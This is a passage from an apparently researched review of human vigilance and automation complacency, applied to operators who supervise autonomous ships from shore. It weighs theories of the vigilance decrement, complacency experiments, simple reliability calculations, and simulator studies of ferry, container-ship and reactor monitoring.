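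The best physical evidence comes from transcranial Doppler sonography, which uses ultrasound to measure blood flow to the brain. Flow tends to fall during a vigilance task, and Warm and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that resources run down. Chong and Baldwin urge caution because blood flow and energy use are separate processes, and the brain's total energy use hardly changes between work and rest. They also complain that after decades of research, researchers still have no agreed definition of a "resource".

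They suggest that activity strengthens connections between brain cells until the accumulated load becomes tiring, and that sleep reverses the process. This may explain tiredness at the end of a long day, but it fits less well with Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break could restore performance, unless something quicker than sleep also reduces the load.

### Mindlessness

Robertson, Manly and colleagues proposed that when a task becomes monotonous, people stop directing their attention deliberately and respond out of habit. They studied this with the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people press a key for nearly every item but must hold back when a rare target appears. Someone responding out of habit presses anyway. Gouraud and colleagues cite a result from this task in which people caught more targets when targets were more common, presumably because frequent targets break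 up the routine.

Vigilance tasks impose a substantial workload and can be very stressful. Grier and colleagues (2003) used this as an argument against the theory that people respond mindlessly, since mindless responding should not be a strain. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* mentions another finding that is hard for the theory to explain. The decrement occurs even when people can confirm or correct each response, which should catch many slips made out of habit.

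The test is also a poor model of a ship watch because it measures whether people can interrupt a stream of actions, while a shore operator has to start acting after hours of doing nothing. Mindlessness seems more relevant to the operator's hourly rounds. If she opens each ship's panels in the same order every hour, she may start clicking through them without reading the values.

### Shrinking capacity

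Young and Stanton (2002) proposed that attentional capacity grows and shrinks with demand. An operator monitoring six trouble-free ships needs little capacity, so hers shrinks. She notices nothing wrong until another vessel fails to give way. Then the work exceeds her reduced capacity, though she could have managed it easily if she had been busy beforehand. They argue in *Attention and automation* that underload can be at least as harmful as overload.

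Their early experiments supported this view. In *Automotive automation* (1997), they reported that automation reduced drivers' workload in a simulator, and that a significant proportion of drivers could not effectively take back control when the automation failed. Krulewitz and colleagues' finding that detection was poor after a switch from a slow task to a fast one is also consistent with this view.

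Neither result shows directly that capacity had shrunk, because the drivers may instead have noticed the failure late or not known what the car was doing. The theory also doesn't fully explain the vigilance decrement. If demand stays at the same low level, capacity should shrink to match it and then remain steady, so a further fall in detection needs another explanation. The theory also doesn't explain why performance declines on demanding tasks.

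### Failing control over attention

Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to combine the two sides in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015). They assume that a person's total resources stay constant and that the mind wanders by default. Executive control, the ability to keep attention on a chosen goal, limits this wandering. As control weakens during a watch, a growing share of the same resources goes to unrelated thoughts.

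The theory explains why people's minds wander more on easy tasks, with little harm at first. An easy task leaves mental resources to spare, and performance suffers only when mind wandering takes resources that the task needs. The theory also explains how an operator can find the watch tiring without having depleted those resources, since she has to keep resisting her mind's default tendency to wander.

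Martínez-Pérez and colleagues (2021) consider this the account that best integrates the findings on declining performance, but few studies have tested it directly. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) reports that vigilance and executive control declined together. However, Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between the two declines as relatively small, and another study found no loss of executive control over time. Hemmerich and colleagues also find the reason given for the decline in control rather abstract. Thomson and his co-authors suggest that people adopt less effortful ways of working because targets are unlikely, but this does not explain how people decide that the effort is no longer worthwhile.

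### The cost of forgone alternatives

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) propose in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* that people continually, and not necessarily consciously, weigh the benefit of a task against the value of whatever else they could be doing. They suggest that the feeling of effort reflects the value of the alternatives people give up. After an hour of green flags, the operator has learned that looking at the radar is seldom useful, while her own thoughts, a conversation or her phone remain attractive.

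The model implies that a centre could make monitoring harder without changing the display, by putting something more interesting within reach. It also implies that performance should decline less when the task matters to the person doing it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which sensitivity did not decline over time among people examining mammograms, where a miss could have grave consequences. The stakes may explain this, but reading mammograms also differs from a laboratory watch in other ways.

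Helton and Russell (2015) object that Kurzban and colleagues misrepresent the resource theory. They argue that critics have confused it with ego depletion, an idea from social psychology in which all self-control draws on one reserve of willpower. The resource theory of vigilance concerns specific executive resources. On this reading, Mackworth's telephone call could have helped because talking let the resources used for watching the clock recover.

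The opportunity-cost model has a weakness too, because whatever an operator does, one can say afterwards that she must have valued it more than the alternatives. A fair test has to measure or manipulate the value of those alternatives in advance.

### What each theory predicts

Theorists have stated some of the predictions in the table themselves, and the others follow from the mechanisms they propose.

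| Theory | Rest break | Extra task | More signals | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling arousal | Helps if it is stimulating | Helps, up to a point | Help | Helps |
| Depleted resources | Helps | Harms if it needs the same resources | No help, and harm if they add work | May raise effort, but the decline continues |
| Mindlessness | Helps by breaking the routine | Helps unless it becomes routine too | Help | Helps |
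| Shrinking capacity | No help, because demand falls further | Helps | Help if they raise demand | No clear prediction |
| Failing control | Helps if control recovers | Helps if it leaves less room for mind wandering | Help | Helps if it strengthens control |
| Forgone alternatives | Helps if the operator can do something she prefers | Helps if it makes the watch more worthwhile, but may compete with it | Help, because looking pays off more often | Helps while it outweighs the alternatives |

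Nearly all the theories predict some benefit from breaks, so testing breaks is a poor way to choose between them. The effect of more signals is also limited evidence, because people may just be adjusting how often they report a signal to match the true rate, as Craig suggested. If so, part of the vigilance decrement is learning and requires no loss of attention. The six theories are then needed mainly to explain lapses, slower responses and any real fall in sensitivity.

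Giving people extra tasks is a better way to tell the theories apart, but the results are mixed. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined markedly under both low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load. This would reconcile the overload and underload theories, since performance could decline for either reason depending on the task. Later studies have not always found the same pattern.

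Rann and Almor designed their multitasking study to look for several mechanisms at once. While tracking a moving target with a steering wheel, people pressed a pedal for every letter that appeared except X. The letters came after gaps of one, two or four seconds in the first experiment and one or four seconds in the second. In the second experiment, people's responses steadily slowed with four-second gaps. With one-second gaps, they kept up their speed, but their hits rose at first and then fell. Tracking got worse throughout in both conditions.

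Rann and Almor attribute the slower responses at the easy pace to underload, and the decline in hits and poorer tracking at the fast pace to overload. People maintained their speed but let their accuracy fall, which Rann and Almor interpret in terms of opportunity costs. In the first experiment, people sustained their performance best with two-second gaps, which may indicate that a moderate level of demand is favourable.

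The study offers some evidence that more than one mechanism can operate in the same person within minutes. It does not establish which ones, because the researchers inferred each mechanism from the shape of a performance curve and did not measure arousal or mind wandering. The easy condition was also very different from monitoring a ship on the open sea, since four letters in five required a response and, in the first experiment, each slow stretch lasted only about a minute.

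Offering a reward is the clearest way to test the two theories. Mindlessness theory predicts that a reward will improve sustained attention, whereas resource theory predicts that people need rest. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016) compares the theories on this point and reports that the prospect of money can reduce the decline. Massar and colleagues likewise found that people rewarded for good performance did better, stayed engaged for longer and had larger pupils before each signal. So at least some of the attention lost during a watch is still available when people have a reason to use it.

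The benefit may be brief. In another experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, a reward introduced during the task improved performance only for a short time. A simple weighing of effort against reward doesn't easily explain this, because a continuing reward should keep working. One proposal combines that weighing with a limited energy supply. Brain cells may have a small energy reserve, stored as glycogen, which they use when a task demands extra activity and the reward justifies it. This could explain a short recovery followed by another decline, but there is little direct evidence for it so far. A bonus for spotting hazards might therefore improve an operator's attention while the ship passes through a fishing ground, but these experiments give little reason to expect the effect to last through a four-hour watch.

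## Does a more reliable automated system make its supervisor miss more?

As a ship's automation becomes more reliable, its operator has less reason to watch it closely and fewer chances to practise taking over. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced.

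### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's research that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring. But someone must then notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not check equipment carefully after it has worked acceptably for a long time. The same pattern appeared in the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Making operators keep a log gives little protection, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

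Her claim that this kind of monitoring is "humanly impossible" goes further than the evidence. In most laboratory watches, detection falls in the first half hour but stays well above zero. The evidence does support the weaker conclusion that the operator should not be a centre's only safeguard against a failure that raises no alarm.

Operators also struggle to judge whether an automatic system is deciding correctly. Designers install it because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. A shore operator can see that a change of course looks sensible, but she cannot verify how the ship classified every echo. Trying to check everything can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the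 computer added to their workload.

Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a ship's steering gear slowly loses force, the autopilot applies more and more rudder to hold the course, so the track on the operator's chart stays straight until the rudder reaches its limit. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for such unusual trends themselves, and to fail obviously.

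Taking over manual control requires skills that fade without use. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. A person who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. She also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the process, which manual operators used to gain by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. A takeover also requires more skill than normal operation because it is usually prompted by something unusual.

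Bainbridge therefore thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. She suggested simulator practice or a short period of manual control in each shift. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

Porathe expects operators ashore to lose the same skills, including what he calls "ship sense". He doubts that they could manoeuvre a ship entirely by hand long after losing these skills, and thinks it might be safer for them to set a heading and speed or drag waypoints on a chart. The loss may not show at first. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The chief engineers now moving ashore in Norway likewise bring experience from working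 aboard.

### Catching the failures that automation misses

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument. The first experimental evidence of complacency came ten years later, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed.

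The researchers defined reliability as the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. It stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. For comparison, Gouraud and colleagues report that participants detected over 70% of malfunctions when they did the monitoring task by hand.

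The main difference in this experiment was between constant and changing reliability, and the constant conditions included a low level as well as a high one. The result suggests that people catch fewer failures when a system's reliability never varies, but it does not show that they catch fewer as the system becomes more reliable.

When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of changes in the automation's reliability. This is encouraging for a quiet watch, which is mostly monitoring. But the automation failed repeatedly within each half-hour session, giving participants regular reminders to look, while a shore operator may get none for months. Her other ships, paperwork and thoughts also compete for her attention. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may free attention for unrelated thoughts, but accept that mind wandering could come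 first and encourage complacency.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to the conditions of a ship watch by making the automation fail only once, either early or late in a session. People who also had other tasks to perform were more likely to miss the late failure than the early one. By then they had been watching for longer and had seen the automation work correctly for longer. The comparison therefore cannot separate a vigilance decrement from complacency, but it does show that a single failure is harder to catch after an uneventful stretch.

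A few failures may help keep a supervisor alert. The human factors website Visual Expert describes a 2020 driving simulation by Fu, Johns and colleagues in which an automated car failed to detect some pedestrians crossing its path. The supervisors in those trials reacted quickly and avoided collisions. This result is only suggestive for ships, because hazards on the open sea are far less frequent than crossing pedestrians.

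People do not always adjust their behaviour when a system's reliability changes. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of research on complacency, Gawron (2019) describes experiments by Riley in which students kept a marker on target by hand and could let a computer classify characters as letters or numbers. The computer was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% of students used it under normal conditions, and 50% when the workload was high. That proportion did not fall after the computer failed. In a later experiment, a third of pilots kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. A shore operator might therefore be slow to change her habits after a software update makes her ships better or worse.

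### Regaining control after a failure

Even an operator who notices a failure may take too long to deal with it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people perform a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They varied how much control people had over the decisions, and then made the expert system fail. People who had been out of the loop took longer to decide what to do and had poorer situation awareness. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

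Their main measure of performance was how long people took to decide after the failure, so the result concerns recovery and doesn't show how often operators would miss a hazard. Other studies suggest that passive monitoring can also harm detection. Gouraud and colleagues cite work by Endsley and Rodgers in which air traffic controllers were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft while passively watching recorded traffic.

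One possible remedy is to automate less of each decision. Kaber and Endsley (1997), whose scheme Gawron reproduces, divided control into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both.

A ship run on the MUNIN plan fits their ninth level, supervisory control, because the person and the computer both monitor while the computer does everything else. At the fifth level, decision support, both generate options, the person chooses, and the computer carries out the choice. A shore operator at this level would have to choose how to avoid another vessel, so she would probably know more about the traffic, but she might not keep up with six ships. The ship would also need a safe fallback for when she did not answer.

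### Complacency as a division of attention

Researchers first tried to measure the attitude behind complacency. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a scale of 20 statements that people agree or disagree with to varying degrees, including one about whether cash machines save time over bank tellers. Gawron describes a later experiment by Prinzel and colleagues (2001) in which 40 students completed this scale and then two 40-minute sessions with an automated monitoring task, fuel management and tracking. Students who scored high for complacency potential did worse at monitoring.

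They also did worse at the manual tracking task. If they had simply trusted the automation and focused on tracking, they should have tracked at least as well as other people. Scores on the scale also correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs (0.71). The scale may therefore measure a general tendency to be inattentive as well as trust in machines.

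Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and attributed complacency to where people direct their attention. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and people then check the automation less often. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. This explanation fits the 1993 experiment, where detection was poor among people who had other tasks and good among those who only monitored.

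Eye movements provide more direct evidence. In several studies that Gouraud and colleagues cite, operators looked at the raw information less often when using automation than when working manually. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces both the basic effect and the effect of changing reliability in a computer simulation of human performance. This suggests that complacency can be explained without assuming that operators are self-satisfied, although a model that fits known results does not prove that people work the same way.

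Competing tasks also matter outside the laboratory. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley (1996) of 143 incidents in a US database of confidential aviation safety reports. The most common error of situation awareness was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. The researchers counted over-reliance on automation as a separate reason. In a 1972 accident near Miami, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were concentrating on a warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

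In the same database, Mosier and colleagues found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of incidents where investigators suspected over-reliance. This percentage does not measure how often reliable automation causes a miss, because the database leaves out the many flights on which pilots relied on automation and nothing went wrong.

### When checking rarely is the right choice

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that researchers were too quick to infer complacency from a missed failure. A sensible operator will seldom check a system that almost never fails, so she will sometimes miss a failure. Researchers can call her complacent only if they show that she checked less often than was optimal. Moray and Inagaki add that calling an operator complacent blames her for what may be poor design (quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on accident investigation).

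A simple model shows why rare checks can be optimal. Suppose that faults that raise no flag occur at a rate of λ per ship-hour, and that the operator checks a ship every T hours. Each check costs a, in time taken from other work, and each hour that a fault goes unnoticed costs b. On average, a fault begins halfway between checks and goes unnoticed for T/2 hours. The cost per ship-hour is then:

a/T + λbT/2

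This is lowest when T = √(2a/λb). If the system becomes ten times more reliable, λ falls to a tenth and the best interval grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. An operator who was right to check each ship every hour should now check every 3.2 hours. Each fault will then go unnoticed for about 95 minutes on average instead of 30. But there are only a tenth as many faults, so ships spend about 68% less time with unnoticed faults and are safer overall.

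The model suits a fault whose harm grows steadily, such as a slow leak, but not a fishing boat ahead, which the operator must see before it is too late to turn. If the boat is visible for half an hour before that point, the operator has to check at least every half hour to be sure of seeing it in time, however rare such boats are. Greater reliability would not lengthen that interval until such boats became so rare that checking for them was no longer worthwhile at all.

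*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates an optimal pattern of checking for a flight simulation with one automated task. That pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. The paper then applies the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, as the complacency explanation predicts. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made it less efficient. The finding gives some support to Moray and Inagaki, although it comes from a simulation, where the losses from checking and from missing something were much easier to define than they are at sea.

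*Complacency*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, adds that people can miss a signal because of low sensitivity or a strict response criterion, however often they check. The 1993 experiment provides some evidence against these explanations. People who only monitored caught failures very efficiently, so the failures must have been visible enough to detect. The extra misses among people with other tasks probably came from where they were looking.

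Researchers can measure checking directly, for example from eye movements, without waiting for a supervisor to miss something. Bahner and colleagues (2008) proposed comparing people's rate of checking with an optimal rate, but researchers still have to work out what that rate is.

An operator's own experience is a poor guide to how reliable the system is. Suppose she monitors three ships during 160 twelve-hour shifts a year, or 5,760 ship-hours. If no problem occurs all year, she can be 95% confident only that problems are rarer than about one per 1,920 ship-hours. She may feel that the system never fails, but a failure rate of one per 2,000 ship-hours would still be consistent with her experience. If she cuts back her checks because of one quiet year, she may therefore be checking too little.

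Aerossurance describes a similar inference among British track workers at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in 2015. They had walked along a line safely while trains were running, assumed they could do so again after lunch, and narrowly avoided being hit by a train. The team blamed complacency. Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, would ask instead whether people misjudged the risk or knew it and accepted it. A remote operations centre can show operators the whole fleet's failure record if they misjudge the risk, but it would have to change its rules or priorities if they knowingly accept too much risk.

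Gawron reports that Ropelewski used the 1992 crash of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg as an example of pilots relying too heavily on automation. That label can leave out how the design contributed. Gouraud and colleagues explain that the pilots had selected the wrong units for the descent, so the aircraft came down much more steeply than they expected. The pilots failed to catch the error, which was hard to see because the units appeared on the selection button and not on the display.

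Moray and Inagaki are right that a miss alone does not prove complacency. But a centre cannot assume that rational behaviour is safe, because an operator may reasonably decide that a check is not worth her effort even though the people aboard a fishing boat would want her to make it.

### What a tenfold gain in reliability changes

Suppose an event needing a takeover occurs on average once per 2,000 ship-hours, and each operator monitors three ships in 12-hour shifts. Each shift covers 36 ship-hours, so an operator meets one event in about 56 shifts. A software update then makes the ships ten times more reliable. The table also assumes that operators work 160 shifts a year and that events occur independently at a constant rate. All its figures are invented or follow from these assumptions.

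| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ship-hours per event | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Average shifts per event | 56 | 556 |
| Chance of an event in a given shift | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| Events per operator per year | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| Chance of a year with no event | 6% | 75% |
| Events in 2 million ship-hours | 1,000 | 100 |

Before the update, most operators deal with a few real events a year. Afterwards, an operator waits about three and a half years on average for one, and nearly a quarter would work for five years without any. Real work no longer gives operators enough practice, so the centre would have to provide it in a simulator. Operators also come to expect that nothing will happen, because almost every shift is uneventful.

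The total number of missed events depends on both the number of events and the share that operators miss. If reliability improves by a factor of k, the miss rate also has to rise by a factor of k to cancel the gain. With a tenfold improvement:

| Miss rate before | Events missed before, out of 1,000 | Miss rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 20% |
| 5% | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 100 | 100% |
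| 30% | 300 | Impossible |

If operators missed 30% of events before the update, they could miss all 100 remaining events and the fleet would still have 200 fewer misses. A more reliable system can therefore make its supervisor miss a larger share of events and still greatly reduce the number missed. Complacency matters more when the improvement is modest. If the update had only halved the number of events, a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 60% would leave the number of misses unchanged.

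Slow recovery also reduces the gain. Suppose operators first detect 90% of 1,000 events and deal with 95% of those they detect in time, so 145 end badly. After the update, there are only 100 events, but operators detect 70% of them and deal with 70% of those they detect in time. The share that ends badly rises from 14.5% to 51%, while the number falls from 145 to 51.

These calculations assume that the remaining events are as easy to spot as the old ones, which may be too optimistic because engineers are likely to fix common and well-understood problems first. Suppose 900 of the original 1,000 events were easy and operators missed 18 of them, while the other 100 were hard and operators missed 82. The overall miss rate was 10%. If the update removes all the easy events, equally attentive operators will miss 82 of the remaining 100. Their miss rate has risen from 10% to 82% without any complacency,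 and the fleet has only 18 fewer misses. Even a small loss of attention could then cancel that reduction.

The centre may also use part of the gain to give each operator more ships. After the update, an operator with six ships would meet an event about once in 278 shifts, compared with once in 556 with three ships. She would get more practice but give each ship less attention.

After the update, the centre would also find it hard to tell how well its operators were performing. With 20 operators, it would see about six events a year instead of 58. Even if operators missed 30% of events, there would be a 12% chance that they caught all six. Some misses would also have no consequences, so the centre might never learn of them.

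## What have experiments with operators of ships and other unmanned vehicles found?

Because real events are scarce, researchers use simulators. They can have someone monitor a ship for a chosen time, stage a hazard that the automation mishandles, and record what the person does. But a realistic quiet watch takes hours and yields only one truly unexpected event per person. The best-controlled ship experiment therefore used a passive watch of half an hour at most. Evidence about longer watches comes mainly from people monitoring simulated reactors and airliners.

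### Half an hour watching a ferry

Veitch's thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), presents the Shore Control Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, a full-scale prototype of a remote operations centre. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues had 32 people supervise simulated autonomous vessels and intervene in an emergency. Sixteen were licensed navigators who worked on ferries in coastal Norway, and the other sixteen regularly played video games. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up in detail and analyses the collisions.

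The vessel was a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. When another boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass, as its designers intended. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat, which would hit it unless the operator switched to manual control and steered clear with a joystick. Nothing had broken down, but the ferry could not handle two boats on a collision course.

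Each person dealt with two emergencies, first a handover and then a takeover. Veitch and colleagues varied five other things:

| Factor | Conditions compared | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or gamers | Neither group excelled over the other |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor, although it affected boredom |
| Vessels supervised | One or three | Worse with three |
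| Time available to act | 60 or 20 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | Present or absent | Worse without it |

Cheng and colleagues measured how long people took to switch to manual control, how close the boats were at that moment, and how close they came afterwards. The time available mattered most for taking control, followed by the difficulty of the task and whether the system gave a warning. They analysed this last factor in place of decision support.

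The second boat hit the ferry before the operator took control in ten sessions, and afterwards in three more. If the data cover both emergencies for all 32 people, about one in five emergencies ended in a collision. From the same data, Cheng and colleagues estimated that an operator in the harder condition, with three ferries, would fail to take control in time in 31% of cases.

In their analysis, monitoring time had no significant effect on its own, but it did in combination with the time available to act. Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) described the same combined effect in a preprint of the main paper. One plausible explanation is that a longer watch slows the operator's response by a few seconds, which she can spare when she has a minute to act but which may decide the outcome when she has only 20 seconds.

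The preprint also reports that gamers did better than navigators in some combinations of conditions, whereas the published article reports that neither group excelled. With so many possible combinations and only 32 people, some differences are likely to appear by chance, so both combined effects are tentative until another experiment repeats them.

### What a short ferry watch can show

Half an hour should be long enough to detect the early part of a vigilance decrement. In Teichner's review of laboratory tasks, at least half of the decline came within 15 minutes. Cheng and colleagues chose the two durations for a similar reason, expecting people to stay vigilant for five minutes but probably not for 20 to 30. The small effect of monitoring time is therefore mildly reassuring about the first half hour, but it is weak evidence about an operator's fourth hour of uneventful monitoring or about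 habits formed over months with a reliable ship.

The watch was also busier than one on the open sea, and the operator had something to follow almost all the time. At three knots, the ferry takes about a minute to cross the canal, and it went back and forth throughout. The operator received messages when the ferry was docking or when a boat had come within detection range. There were up to ten boats in the lighter traffic and up to fifteen in the heavier.

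A more serious limit is that the experiment left out failure to monitor the screens. Cheng and colleagues identified this as a possible human error but excluded it because they required participants to keep watching. That was sensible for studying how people take control, but looking away is one of the main ways boredom might cause a miss, so the experiment probably understates the harm a dull watch would do at a real centre.

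The emergencies also came in a fixed order. Participants had already dealt with one before they had to detect a problem unprompted, so they probably expected another.

The experiment may have had too few participants to detect a short delay in taking over. If 16 people watched for each length of time and their takeover times had a standard deviation of five seconds, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a little under an 80% chance of detecting a five-second delay, but less than a 40% chance of detecting a three-second one. In three seconds the second boat, travelling at about five knots, would cover nearly eight metres, more than its own length, so the experiment could have missed a delay large enough to cause a collision. These probabilities are only rough estimates because the experiment's actual design was more complicated.

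The method that Cheng and colleagues used to estimate failure rates can hide this uncertainty. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which factors influence which outcomes, and drew an arrow only where a statistical test found a significant effect. A factor that narrowly failed the test got no arrow of its own, so the finished model leaves out an effect that may be real.

The stronger finding, that people did worse with three ferries, is also hard to interpret because those operators faced heavier traffic and had to switch their main view between ferries, while operators with one ferry could keep the same view throughout. The three-ferry condition was harder overall, but the result does not show how much of the difficulty came from the extra ferries, so we cannot infer from it whether six ships on an empty ocean would be too many.

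Both time limits are short for a merchant ship. The second boat started about 50 metres away in the 20-second condition and about 150 in the 60-second condition. An operator on an ocean watch will often have longer, though perhaps not if she notices a fishing boat late. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover Preliminary Results* (2025) addresses how long an operator needs to take over a larger ship. It starts from the view, which it traces to driving research, that people's minds drift when a task does not require them to interact with the system.

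### Looking without noticing

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attention is on something else. *Gorillas on a boat* (2023) tested for it by putting a gorilla among the passengers of a simulated autonomous ferry. Half of the 32 participants did not report the gorilla, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 16 had looked straight at it.

This makes eye tracking a weaker method for studying complacency, because eye movements can show how often an operator checks a display but not whether she took in what was there. A centre that tracked its operators' eyes would have recorded those 12 people as having made the check.

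Gamers and navigators missed the gorilla at similar rates. People supervising three ferries were more likely to miss it than those supervising one. The length of the watch, again 5 or 30 minutes, made no clear difference. The number of participants and the conditions match those in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, so these were probably the same people. The two papers should therefore not count as independent evidence that half an hour of monitoring does little harm.

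The evidence on the length of the watch is weak because an experiment this small could miss a large effect. Suppose half of the participants watched for each length of time, and 5 of 16 missed the gorilla after the short watch and 11 of 16 after the long one. The miss rate would have more than doubled, from 31% to 69%. Yet an exact test, the usual choice for such small numbers, would give a p-value of about 0.08, which researchers would not normally call significant.

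The overall miss rate is also imprecise. Since 16 of 32 people missed the gorilla, the rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Even a third would be a concern if it applied to hazards, but the gorilla was a passenger and posed no threat to navigation. Operators who are looking for boats on a collision course may notice one more readily than they would a gorilla. But a faint radar echo is harder to recognise, once noticed, than a gorilla is.

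### Losing track of a remote ship

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg have studied whether operators ashore understand what is happening to their ships. For *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, Man, Weber and colleagues (2018) built a prototype control station on top of a complete ship's bridge system. Six people used it to monitor and control simulated unmanned cargo ships in a series of scenarios. The researchers assessed their performance and asked them to rate their own situation awareness.

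They concluded that human problems, prominently the limits of what operators could perceive, could remain even when every technical component was supposedly reliable. This suggests that an operator may be out of the loop because her displays omit information, as well as because her attention has drifted during a long watch. The engineers who told Man and Persson that they often noticed faults by sound or smell described a similar loss of information. However, the trials had six participants and did not compare longer and shorter watches, so they cannot show how situation awareness changes with time on task.

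*Command and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, another Chalmers paper, questions how well decision support would serve an operator who is monitoring several vessels when a complex system suddenly fails. If she cannot see how the system reached its decisions, she may not have time to work out what has gone wrong. The paper leaves open whether artificially intelligent support would keep her in the loop or reduce her overall awareness, and says this will probably depend on the quality of the interface.

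In the ferry experiment, people performed worse without decision support, which is good evidence that the support helps immediately in an emergency. The experiment does not show whether people would become dependent on the support over time, because they used it for only a few minutes.

### Four hours controlling a container ship

Li, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested sleepiness over a longer period in *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue*. Six male postgraduate students of navigation, with an average age of about 25, remotely operated a simulated container ship in two four-hour sessions. The ship left Yantian port in Shenzhen, followed the coast for two hours and then returned. One session ran from 8:00 to 12:00 and the other from 19:00 to 23:00, in random order.

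Participants rated their sleepiness on the nine-point Karolinska scale, averaging 2.9 in the morning and 4.7 in the evening. Sleepiness rose for about the first hour and a half of the session and then levelled off. The paper's abstract puts the evening peak at two hours, but the results section reports a two-hour peak only for the interval between heartbeats.

Their reactions were also slower in the evening. The average response to a sound took 536 milliseconds, compared with 475 in the morning, and choosing between responses took 533 milliseconds instead of 489. Reaction times did not differ significantly on the simplest test, which required one response to one signal. The delays matter only as a sign that people were less alert, since a container ship moves less than a metre in 60 milliseconds. Li and colleagues did not report how many hazards people missed or how late they responded to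 them.

The participants in this study had to control the ship as well as monitor it, and every half hour they dealt with an event such as another ship, a beacon in the way or a change in the weather. After each of the eight 25-minute stages, they spent five minutes in a separate room on questionnaires and reaction tests while someone else minded the simulation. Mackworth's observers recovered after a single telephone call, so these interruptions may have prevented much of the decline that an unbroken watch would produce.

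The weather makes the pattern over time harder to interpret. Sleepiness stopped rising at the end of the third stage, but the fourth stage had a thunderstorm and the fifth had heavy rain. The last stage, in which participants brought the ship into port, was the hardest of all. They may have stopped getting sleepier because the work suddenly became more demanding, rather than because sleepiness naturally levels off after 90 minutes. On an empty ocean, where demand would keep falling, sleepiness could keep rising.

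The evening session also ended at 23:00, before sleepiness usually peaks. It can show that people are sleepier after a day awake than in the morning, but it does not represent a night watch. These limitations make the levelling-off point a poor basis for setting shift length.

People's hearts beat slightly faster in the evening, at an average of 81 beats a minute compared with 77, even though they felt sleepier. They also rated their workload higher, at 44 compared with 36 on the NASA scale. Perhaps they had to try harder to control the ship when they were tired. A centre that relied on heart rate alone might judge a sleepy operator to be more alert.

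### A simulated reactor and an alarm

Operators in nuclear power station control rooms, like those in remote operations centres, may go for hours without having to act and then face a complicated fault. Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, reproduced this in a four-hour simulation. Each of 36 participants watched a display of one reactor until an alarm sounded, after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours. They then had to identify the fault and follow a written procedure that should have taken about 20 minutes.

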